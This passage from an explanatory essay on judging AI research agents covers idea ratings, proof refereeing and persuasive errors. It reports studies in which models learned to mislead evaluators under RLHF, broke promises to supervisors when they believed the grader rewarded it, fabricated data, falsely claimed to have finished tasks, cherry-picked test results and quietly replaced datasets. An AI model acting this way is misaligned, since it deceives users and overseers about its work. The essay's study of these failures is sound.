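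On new pairs, the biology model picked the idea that the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The AI judges did so only 30–43% of the time for novelty. They scored below chance because they often gave both ideas the same score, which could never match the scientist's preference. When the team asked the same judges directly which idea was more novel, they matched the scientist 53–61% of the time. The biology model beat the best of these results by about 8 percentage points, and a version trained on all four fields beat it by only one or two. The judges' direct answers were less dependable, though, because they changed when the team swapped the two ideas or reworded the question.

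The paper also reports that the reward model scored above the rate of agreement between human reviewers, which was 61%. But that rate comes from reviews of whole conference papers, so it's a poor guide to how often two scientists would agree about a hypothesis.

The reward model is also given the rater's own hypotheses. Since scientists tend to find ideas similar to their own more probable and less novel, the model could do fairly well just by measuring similarity. Ranking the same pairs by similarity alone would show how much of the 69% similarity explains.

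A perfect score on this test would show only that the model can predict what a scientist will say about an idea. Scientists' opinions also change, so a model trained on one year's ratings may need retraining later. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured this change by having the same people rate the same idea on two occasions.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

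Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang of Stanford University ran the best-known test of whether idea ratings hold up. It had two parts, both about research on language models. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 experts reviewed ideas without knowing where they came from. Human experts wrote 49 of the ideas, an AI system generated another 49, and a person picked the last 49 from the same system's output. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after it removed near-duplicates.

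Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human ideas 4.84. They also found the AI ideas more exciting, and their feasibility ratings for the two groups did not differ significantly.

For the second part, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method, and had three months to write a short paper. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the results, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

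| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. For effectiveness, the extra fall was

(6.00 − 4.12) − (4.83 − 4.78) = 1.83 points

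This comparison allows for the possibility that the second group of reviewers was stricter, since that would lower both sets of scores. The extra fall in the AI ideas' scores was statistically significant on all four measures. Human ideas had higher final scores, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but does not establish that the human ideas were better.

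People working on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, against 113 for human ideas, which might explain some of the fall in scores, though they may have spent less time because the ideas weren't working. But reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups, and the people with AI ideas knew their topics slightly better. A more likely explanation is that the first reviewers had to guess how the experiments would turn out. It's odd that novelty scores fell too, since a bad result doesn't make an idea less original. Perhaps some proposals sounded original until reviewers saw what the method involved in practice.

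The model behind these results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now dated, having been released in 2024. There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with newer models. The closest later evidence is *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), which compared AI-generated and human economics research. The AI research scored 2.23 standard deviations lower on idea quality and 0.90 lower on execution, so the early lead that Si and colleagues found for AI ideas may not extend to other fields. The correlation between idea quality and execution quality was only 0.098, which lends some support to the assumption of independent stages in the simple model of research described earlier.

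### How Google's AI co-scientist ranks its hypotheses

A system that produces hundreds of ideas needs a way to choose among them. Google's AI co-scientist, a team of agents originally built on the Gemini 2.0 model, generates hypotheses for a goal set by a scientist. According to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), a quick review based on the model's own knowledge removes hypotheses that aren't novel, and a fuller review checks the rest against the literature. The remaining hypotheses enter a tournament in which a model compares two at a time, and the system develops the best ones further.

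The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Suppose the sulfur hypothesis has a rating of 1300 and the pump hypothesis 1200. The pump hypothesis's expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1300 − 1200) ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.36

After a match, its rating becomes

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one match can move the rating. With K = 32, an upset win takes the pump hypothesis to 1200 + 32 × 0.64 ≈ 1220, and the sulfur hypothesis falls to about 1280. This is the same kind of curve as in the reward model, with different units.

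The pump hypothesis has gained 20 rating points, although no one has examined the catalyst. The ratings are also only relative, so one hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are wrong.

Running more comparisons reduces the effect of random mistakes. If a judge picks the better hypothesis 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the majority verdict of 25 comparisons is right about 85% of the time. But if the judge always prefers the more elaborate mechanism, more comparisons will only make the ranking reflect that preference more precisely.

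Google's team checked the ratings against GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct. This supports using the ratings for questions with known answers, but it can't show that they work for open ones. Laboratories also tested a few of the system's hypotheses. Si and colleagues point out that studies like this had carried out only one or two ideas each, too few for statistical conclusions.

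Testing only the top-ranked hypotheses also doesn't show whether the ranking worked. If three of the top five succeed, the ranking may have worked well, or three-fifths of the whole pool may have been right. A laboratory would have to test some low-ranked hypotheses as well to find out. *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a similar system for biology, also tests the top four hypotheses from each round, using patient data. The paper describes the Elo ratings more modestly, as preferences about what to test first.

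### What an idea rating predicts

For individual ideas, Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between the scores given before and after the work was done. Among the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. If this holds more widely, ratings are of little use for predicting which project will turn out well. But reviewers are inconsistent, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, and inconsistent scoring before and after the work would weaken the correlation even if good ideas did lead to good projects. With 43 projects in one field, the true relationship could be much stronger than it looked.

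Probability of being true is the most promising scale to study, because an experiment can eventually show whether the rating was right. Evaluators could record the ratings, test a random sample of the hypotheses, and see whether those rated 8 or 9 prove true more often than those rated 4 or 5. The ratings that Bao and colleagues collected would be a good place to start. Novelty is harder to check this way, and willingness to pursue an idea may depend on whether the rater has the right equipment.

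Ratings are most useful when tests take a lot of time or money. Running the catalyst on clean gas is fairly cheap, so it makes sense to test the sulfur hypothesis whatever its score. If another hypothesis would take six months to test, the chemist has to rely on somebody's judgement about whether to try it, and a second expert's opinion is probably more useful than another round of the tournament.

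## How a wrong result comes to look right

After an agent carries out an idea, the chemist has to decide whether to believe its report. Some wrong reports are easy to reject, but others contain persuasive errors, which are wrong or unsupported results in a form that a reviewer is likely to accept. An AI research tool can produce these errors even if nobody intended to deceive.

### Review removes the errors that reviewers can see

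Suppose a batch of AI-written catalyst reports contains 100 errors. Fifty are of a kind that the chemist catches 90% of the time, such as a temperature in the wrong units. The other fifty are of a kind that the chemist catches only 10% of the time, such as leaving out samples that didn't fit. For each kind,

errors that survive = errors made × (1 − catch rate)

so 5 unit errors and 45 omissions survive. Review has halved the number of errors, which is well worth doing. But omissions were half of the errors before review and are 90% of them afterwards.

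A second reading by the same chemist, with the same catch rates, would remove only 9 of the remaining 50 errors. The actual number would probably be lower, because people tend to miss the same thing twice. A colleague with the opposite strengths, who catches 10% of unit errors and 90% of omissions, would remove 41.

Training on approval applies the same filter to a model's habits. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, of which two are right, three are obviously wrong, and three are wrong in a way the reviewer misses. The reviewer gives a 1 to the five that look right and a 0 to the rest, so the average reward is 0.625. Under the weighting rule described earlier (reward minus group average), the obvious errors get −0.625, while the hidden errors get +0.375, the same as the right answers. The model then produces more hidden errors in the next batch, and the process repeats. Bowkis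 and colleagues call this optimisation pressure and expect it to be stronger for AI than for human researchers, who also learn what reviewers will accept.

Training can still favor right answers, though. If the reviewer catches even 10% of the hidden errors, a right answer gets an average reward of 1.0 and a hidden error gets 0.9. With that slight advantage, what the model learns depends a lot on whether it can find right answers.

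### Two experiments on training for approval

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF improves answers or only makes them more convincing, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests for each program, a stand-in for the quick checks that people make. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten for each program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after the training.

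| | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely raised the share of correct outputs, but the models made up more convincing statistics and quotations and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Their wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy.

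Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the set-up caused much of this effect. The software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model wasn't given the stories at all. When they reran the training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, the model learned very little, but it didn't become less accurate as its reward rose, so the newer language model also made some difference. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation.

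People did approve more wrong answers, but the cause seems narrower than the paper's title suggests. The question-answering model had little chance of being right, and its judge had no way to check, so training could improve little except how persuasive its answers were. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to ordinary chatbot training. It may be a better guide to the case of the dying catalyst, where the answer might not be in the reactor logs and the judge doesn't know it either.

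A model could also learn a more general strategy than persuasive tricks, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Such a model would behave like an obedient one whenever the grader rewarded what the developer wanted, so ordinary tests couldn't tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

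The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% if it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one hand-picked example, the late version's reasoning included the words "This is explicit deception" before it went ahead.

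None of these tasks was research, and users never had access to these versions of o3. In separate tests of harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, the models' deference to the grader rose clearly on some tasks, but the evidence from realistic programming exercises was mixed. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about training research agents against a rubric. An agent that has learned to do what its grader rewards may run the clean-gas test only if it predicts that the rubric requires it.

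### Mistakes that a person wouldn't make

Reviewers mostly look for errors that they have made or seen colleagues make. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones and may be hard to spot even if they're easy to fix. In their example, an agent builds a test of whether a model is scheming and names the file scheming_test.py. The model can tell from the name that it is being tested, which could ruin the experiment.

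Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found less dramatic examples in two systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen it before. In one experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets for testing its method. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, which was randomly reordered each time. It didn't favour easy datasets.

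Agent Laboratory also had two equally good measures of accuracy to choose from. When one of them came first in the instructions, in all 20 runs it reported only that one. When the other came first, it usually reported both. Its choice had little to do with which measure made the results look better. A reviewer looking for self-serving choices would therefore find nothing wrong, and the finished paper would give no sign that the order of the measures in the instructions had decided part of the method.

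The AI Scientist's bias towards easy datasets was more like a human's. It picked 47% of its datasets from the easiest of five groups when it could see how well earlier methods had done on each one, compared with 18% when it couldn't.

### Results with no record behind them

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, relied on made-up or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks. The paper's claim that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases is based on only these ten of the benchmark's 201 open-ended machine-learning tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate for that agent could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

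When the code crashed or a software package was missing, the agent often wrote a program to generate plausible numbers and reported those as its results, even when it had been told not to fabricate anything. Human reviewers caught some cases because the numbers made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 where random choice should have given about 0.5. An AI judge that could also read the code found more cases.

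An agent can also claim to have finished when it hasn't. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with twelve AI models on 97 scientific tasks. Each task comes with fixed data and a list of what to hand in. In one, the agent must measure how fast cells close a gap in 18 microscope images, then deliver the analysis code, two tables, two plots and a report. The best agents fully completed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%), though average scores for partial work reached 87.9 out of 100.

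Ten of the models ran in Claude Code, for a total of 970 runs, of which 849 failed. In 641 of the failures (75.5%), the agent's final message contained words that claimed completion. So did 90.1% of the 121 successes, or about 109 runs. A user who sees such a message can work out

P(success, if the agent says it has finished) = 109 ÷ (109 + 641) ≈ 14.5%

The user would have put the chance at 12.5% without reading the agent's message, so the message adds almost no information. A run without tool errors is no better a sign of success, because 94% of the successful runs and 81% of the failed ones had at least one.

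These figures come from matching words, so they don't show that the agents lied. An agent may have been sincere in writing "I have completed the analysis" in a run that scored 95 and lacked one column of a table. The claims were less common in runs that scored under 50, at 61%, so the agents had some ability to recognise failure. Su and colleagues also ran each agent only once per task. They develop one of the twelve models, but the test doesn't seem to have favoured it, since *Apodex 1.1* (2026), their report on that model, gives a best pass rate of 12.4%.

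### Choices made after seeing the results

A report can describe real experiments accurately and still mislead. Machine-learning researchers set aside some data, called test data, for a single final check. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods on 1,000 test examples, and each method's true accuracy is 70%. The best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average, by luck alone. If the agent reports only that method, it will seem to have found an improvement of nearly three points.

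Luo and colleagues checked whether the two paper-writing systems choose results this way. They took sets of five finished studies and ranked the studies in each set from best to worst, with the same ranking on the training data and the test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the study ranked best on the training data had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores, as it should at this stage, would have kept choosing the same study.

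| Study chosen | AI Scientist, before | AI Scientist, after | Agent Laboratory, before | Agent Laboratory, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, the AI Scientist more so. The harm in normal use would be smaller, because a method that does well in training usually does well on the test data too.

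Sometimes the systems changed the data. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so no method was likely to score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the data with a smaller selection or new data of its own, and its papers didn't always mention this. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and didn't disclose it either time, although in the log for one run it gave saving time as the reason.

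A vague caveat can hide such a change. A paper might warn that "results may differ on larger datasets", which is true of almost any study. The reader will probably think the author is careful, but still won't know that the agent threw away most of the data. "We used 500 of the 10,000 test examples to save time" would be much more useful, but it would also give a reviewer something to object to. An agent trained on approval therefore has a reason to prefer the vague version. Auditors in *Into the Unknown* saw something similar when agents listed a missed requirement as a limitation although they had time to fix it.

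A reviewer can't be expected to find most of these problems in the paper. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor whether each of several hundred projects contained a particular flaw. With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the logs and code too, it was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The team had planted some of the flaws by hand, so natural ones may be easier or harder to find.

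### Why good writing tells a reader less

Busy reviewers have always used the quality of the writing as a rough guide to the quality of the work. Suppose half of all papers are careful, and that 80% of the careful papers are well written but only 30% of the careless ones. Then

P(careful, if well written) = 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.15) ≈ 73%

If everyone uses AI to polish their prose and every paper is well written, the figure falls to 50%, and the writing says nothing about the work. (It was never a fair guide, since a careful chemist may write poor English.)

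*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and 28,000 peer reviews. Scientists who started drafting with language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. More complex writing used to go with better papers, but among papers written with AI help it went with worse ones. A reviewer who still trusts sophisticated prose may therefore now be favouring weaker papers.

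The study, which first appeared in *Science* in December 2025, concerns human scientists who use AI, not research agents. It also leaves out an obvious problem, invented citations. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the researchers looked only at citations they could confirm as real and are studying invented ones separately.

Papers written entirely by agents show the same gap between writing and substance. In MLR-Bench, AI judges gave them 7.4 to 7.8 out of 10 for clarity, but 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness.

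### Honest error, overclaiming and deception

Suppose an agent writes that sulfur killed the catalyst, and it didn't. The sentence could be wrong for very different reasons.

| What the logs show | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The catalyst survived in clean gas, but that reactor also ran cooler, and the agent didn't notice. | Honest error |
| Sulfur readings rose as activity fell, and the agent never tried clean gas. | Overclaiming |
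| The catalyst died in clean gas too, and the agent left that run out. | Deception |

The chemist can't tell from the sentence alone whether it reflects an honest error, overclaiming or deception, but each calls for a different remedy. More expertise helps with honest errors. A reader can often spot overclaiming by asking what evidence each claim has. The chemist needs records that the agent can't edit to guard against deception.

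People disagree about whether a model can intend to deceive. Evaluators can avoid that argument by asking whether the agent invented evidence or left out records that contradicted its claim. By this test, the made-up results in MLR-Bench count as deception, because the logs recorded the failed runs. The choices that depended on the order of a list look more like honest error. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked measures to make its results look better, and neither system looked at the test data during training. The completion claims in *FrontierChallenge* could be any of the three.

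There is some evidence that most of those claims weren't deception. Su and colleagues also had AI judges score 1,164 runs on six qualities, on a scale from 1 to 4. Every agent's highest or nearly highest score was for faithfulness to what it had observed, and Claude Opus 5 reached 3.95. Every agent's lowest score was for reasoning about limits and failures. This suggests that the agents mostly reported what they saw but didn't notice what was missing. However, some of the judges were models that were also being tested, and the panel couldn't see the agents' private reasoning.

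### Fewer errors, or fewer that anyone catches

Newer agents seem to misreport much less. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra did far better on integrity than the weaker agents, and the agents in the shadow evaluations dropped attractive claims that their evidence contradicted, without a person telling them to. Results like MLR-Bench's 80%, from a model released in early 2025, shouldn't be used to describe agents in late 2026.

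The improvement is less certain on tasks that the agent can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Both are 2026 models, though no longer the newest. Most research tasks aren't impossible, but when a problem is ill-defined, nobody knows in advance which tasks are.

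A fall in the number of errors reviewers find is also hard to interpret. In the example with 100 errors, the chemist caught 50 and missed 50. Suppose a new model makes only 5 unit errors but still makes 50 omissions. The chemist now catches 9.5 errors on average, a fall of 81%, and might well conclude that the problem is nearly solved. But the chemist still misses 45.5 errors on average, only slightly fewer than before.

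To avoid this mistake, evaluators need to know how often reviewers catch each kind of error. They could plant known errors of several kinds in otherwise sound reports and count how many of each kind the reviewers find. This works only for errors that somebody has thought of, so it would probably miss the most unfamiliar ones.

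## Checking mathematical proofs: referees and proof checkers

Persuasive errors should be easier to catch in mathematics than in most fields. The question is fixed in advance, and a finished proof either establishes the theorem or doesn't. The proof also contains all the evidence, so a mathematician can check it without seeing an agent's logs. The chemist with the dying catalyst has none of these advantages. But a reader has to follow every step of a proof, because one false step can invalidate an otherwise correct argument, and finding it can take an expert days.

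### Ten questions without a marking scheme

Some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, avoid this work by asking only for a number or formula that a program can check. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, asks for proofs. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first batch in *First Proof*, with ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a bigger one. The mathematicians had proved each in roughly five pages or less and kept the answers off the internet, so a model was unlikely to have seen them. They released the answers about a week after the questions.

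They deliberately tested only the last and best-specified stage of research. In their view, most of the important work in mathematics is figuring out what the question is and developing a framework for answering it. Even for this last stage, they had no marking scheme. An expert has to read each answer, because a question may have several correct proofs or counterexamples and a grader can't simply compare an answer with the author's.

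Anyone could attempt the questions, and the results were hard to interpret. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026), OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February and believed that at least five were right. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the blogger siliconreckoner quotes OpenAI's explanation that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. The blogger calls this a breach of the rules, though the organisers later wrote that they hadn't enforced any. Either way, a correct proof couldn't show what the model would have done alone. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some of the solutions were also nearly impossible to vet. For the next batch, the organisers decided to run every system themselves and recruit referees.

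### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe what happened in June. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried them on several models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and none of these solved any of the final ten within 30 minutes. The set was therefore harder for AI than a typical lemma. (*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) samples conjectures at random instead.)

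The organisers gave each system 24 hours and no human help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received each problem with a single prompt. The other three systems were harnesses from academic teams. ProofCouncil and a harness from UCLA mainly used the same OpenAI model, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of errors on OpenAI's servers, which left 39 solutions.

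Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade the solutions. Each solution had two or three referees, who knew it only by an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. They chose among four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. Revisions were minor if the referee wouldn't need to check a competent mathematician's fix, and major otherwise. A correct and comprehensible proof couldn't get a grade below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations. The editors then settled on one grade for each solution.

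| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

If the first two grades count as a pass, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at about 27 times the cost. Momus's score may partly reflect a software fault, since its developers found signs that at least four of its calls had gone wrong.

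The time people had needed was a poor guide to what the systems could do. Two mathematicians had spent four or five months in all on Problem 6 and the conjecture behind it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for Problem 6 for about $11. Problem 4 had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it. The best result was ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, on a randomly disturbed heat equation. It took a different route from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

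### Where the proofs went wrong

Many of the failed proofs explained the routine parts in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. Some justified that step with "standard arguments", and others cited a paper for it. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement the system had to prove. On Problem 10, Momus invented a definition.

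Other errors were harder to see. In its attempt at Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result that holds for almost every starting point (the exceptions have probability zero) and used it as if it held for every starting point. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake.

ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relied on a claim that it presented as a known result, but one of its two citations proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees suspected that the claim was true anyway, spent a lot of time trying to prove it themselves, and debated whether the solution deserved rejection or major revisions.

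Some correct proofs also lacked proper attribution. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them didn't cite his paper, even though they reused its labels, and the third cited it only as background for another part. A journal would probably reject a human author's paper for this, but these solutions passed with minor revisions because the mathematics was right.

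### When a blank page beats a wrong proof

Under a simple count of passes, a system loses nothing by submitting a bad proof, but a referee may lose a day. The third batch, in October 2026, therefore gave each solution a correctness score from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank. Suppose for simplicity that a right proof always gets 1 and a wrong one −1. If a draft has probability p of being right, then

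expected score = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

so the system should submit only if p is above 50%. Suppose it has ten drafts. Four have a 90% chance of being right, three have a 60% chance, and three have a 20% chance.

| | Right proofs | Wrong proofs | Score if wrong = 0 | Score if wrong = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit all ten | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Hold back the three weakest | 5.4 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

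On average, holding back the weakest drafts loses 0.6 correct proofs and spares the referees 2.4 wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong proof is c points instead of 1, the system should submit a proof if p, the probability that it is correct, is above c ÷ (1 + c). A mathematician who would lose a week to a wrong proof might want a penalty of 4, which raises the threshold to 80%.

The rule works only if the system can identify weak drafts. A system that estimates a 60% chance for drafts whose actual chance is 20% will submit them.

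First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and their models. The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which gives the official results for comparison with its own system. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

| System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
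| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (five left blank) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, from Anthropic, was the only system that declined any problems. It got three of its five submissions right, a slightly lower rate than GPT-6 Astra, which answered every problem. Declining the other five may still have been a good choice, since nobody knows how Siege's proofs would have scored. Humanize, which ran on a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every submission and would probably have scored higher by declining all ten problems.

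However, the headline results are counts of correct answers, which don't distinguish a blank from a wrong proof. A developer who mainly wants to announce "9 out of 10" still has an incentive to submit all ten drafts. Reporting the average score beside the count would fix this.

According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. That count seems to credit ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to server errors, since the referees had passed only six of its solutions. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* had likewise put the best model's score at "six or seven". The comparison is rough because the problems were different this time and could have proofs of up to 12 pages. But each of the ten was solved by at least one system, and the cost of running OpenAI's model alone fell from $117 to $36.

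MerLean and ProofCouncil both used GPT-6 Astra, but one finished above the model alone and the other below it, so the harness could apparently hurt as well as help. With only ten problems, some of this may be luck.

The referees also scored writing and citations separately. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, although nine of them were correct. Poor exposition also makes it harder to check whether a proof is correct.

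### Can AI do the refereeing?

First Proof needed about thirty specialists for each of its graded batches, so an AI referee would be very useful. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) turned the June referee reports into a test of AI referees called FirstProofGradingBench. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, is a co-author.

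They left out one system, evidently Momus, because its proofs had too many errors. From the rest they kept only solutions that the referees unanimously found either seriously flawed or essentially flawless. That left 16 proofs, 13 of which were flawed, with 24 separate errors. The other three systems had exactly 13 failing solutions in total, so the referees must have agreed that all of them should fail. The NeurIPS committees described earlier disagreed on about a quarter of their papers. Specialists seem to agree much more about whether a proof works than about whether a paper is good, although the First Proof referees could ask each other questions.

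Barkallah and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-5.5 to check proofs. In the first, the model read the whole proof and listed its errors. In the second, it rewrote the proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then checked each module separately. In an example from a mathematics olympiad, one part of a proof shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later part treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. This error is much easier to see when the two statements are side by side than when they are parts of a long argument.

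The scores were

recall = known errors found ÷ all known errors

precision = complaints that match a known error ÷ all complaints

| Method, one run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Module by module | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The first method found about 13 of the 24 errors and the second about 16. Repeated runs raised the second method's recall to 0.71 but barely improved the first's. A checker needs to find only one serious error to reject a proof, so it could reject a larger share of flawed proofs than the share of errors it finds.

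Only three of the benchmark's 16 proofs are correct, so it provides little evidence of how often a checker would reject correct proofs. A checker that rejected everything would be right about 13 of the 16. The selection also removed the proofs with small, fixable gaps, which are probably the hardest to grade.

A larger test suggests that AI checkers still miss many errors. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific error. Even with eight runs, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors, though the test used a smaller and older model, GPT-5.4 mini. In a separate test, *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol score how serious the faults were in proofs from withdrawn conference papers. It gave a flawed proof a worse score than a sound one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That would help an editor decide which proofs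 to read first, but someone would still have to read them.

The software around the checkers can also fail. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a panel of three AI checkers in which two found fatal flaws in a proof and the third crashed. The system recorded the crash as a vote against the proof, so the result looked the same as a unanimous rejection. The proof was wrong in this case, but the same fault could have caused a correct one to be rejected.

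### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean is an ordinary program that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small core program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated axioms, the definitions and the library of earlier results.

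This prevents most of the faults that the First Proof referees found. An author can't skip a step in Lean by saying that it follows from standard arguments. An invented theorem won't be in the library, so the author must either prove it or declare it as an assumption. The length of a proof also matters much less. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) reports computer-generated proofs with a median length of 334 lines, which a person can read. The longest had 333,557 lines and took a computer more than a day to process.

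A person who trusts the kernel can skip all those lines, but still has to read the theorem. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody formalises it like this:

for every even n > 2, there are whole numbers p and q such that p is prime and p + q = n

The author forgot to require that q is prime. An AI system can therefore prove the statement in one line by choosing p = 2 and q = n − 2, and Lean will accept the proof because it is correct, even though the theorem is worthless. This mistake is easy to spot in a one-line statement, but a statement from current research may depend on hundreds of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can have the same effect.

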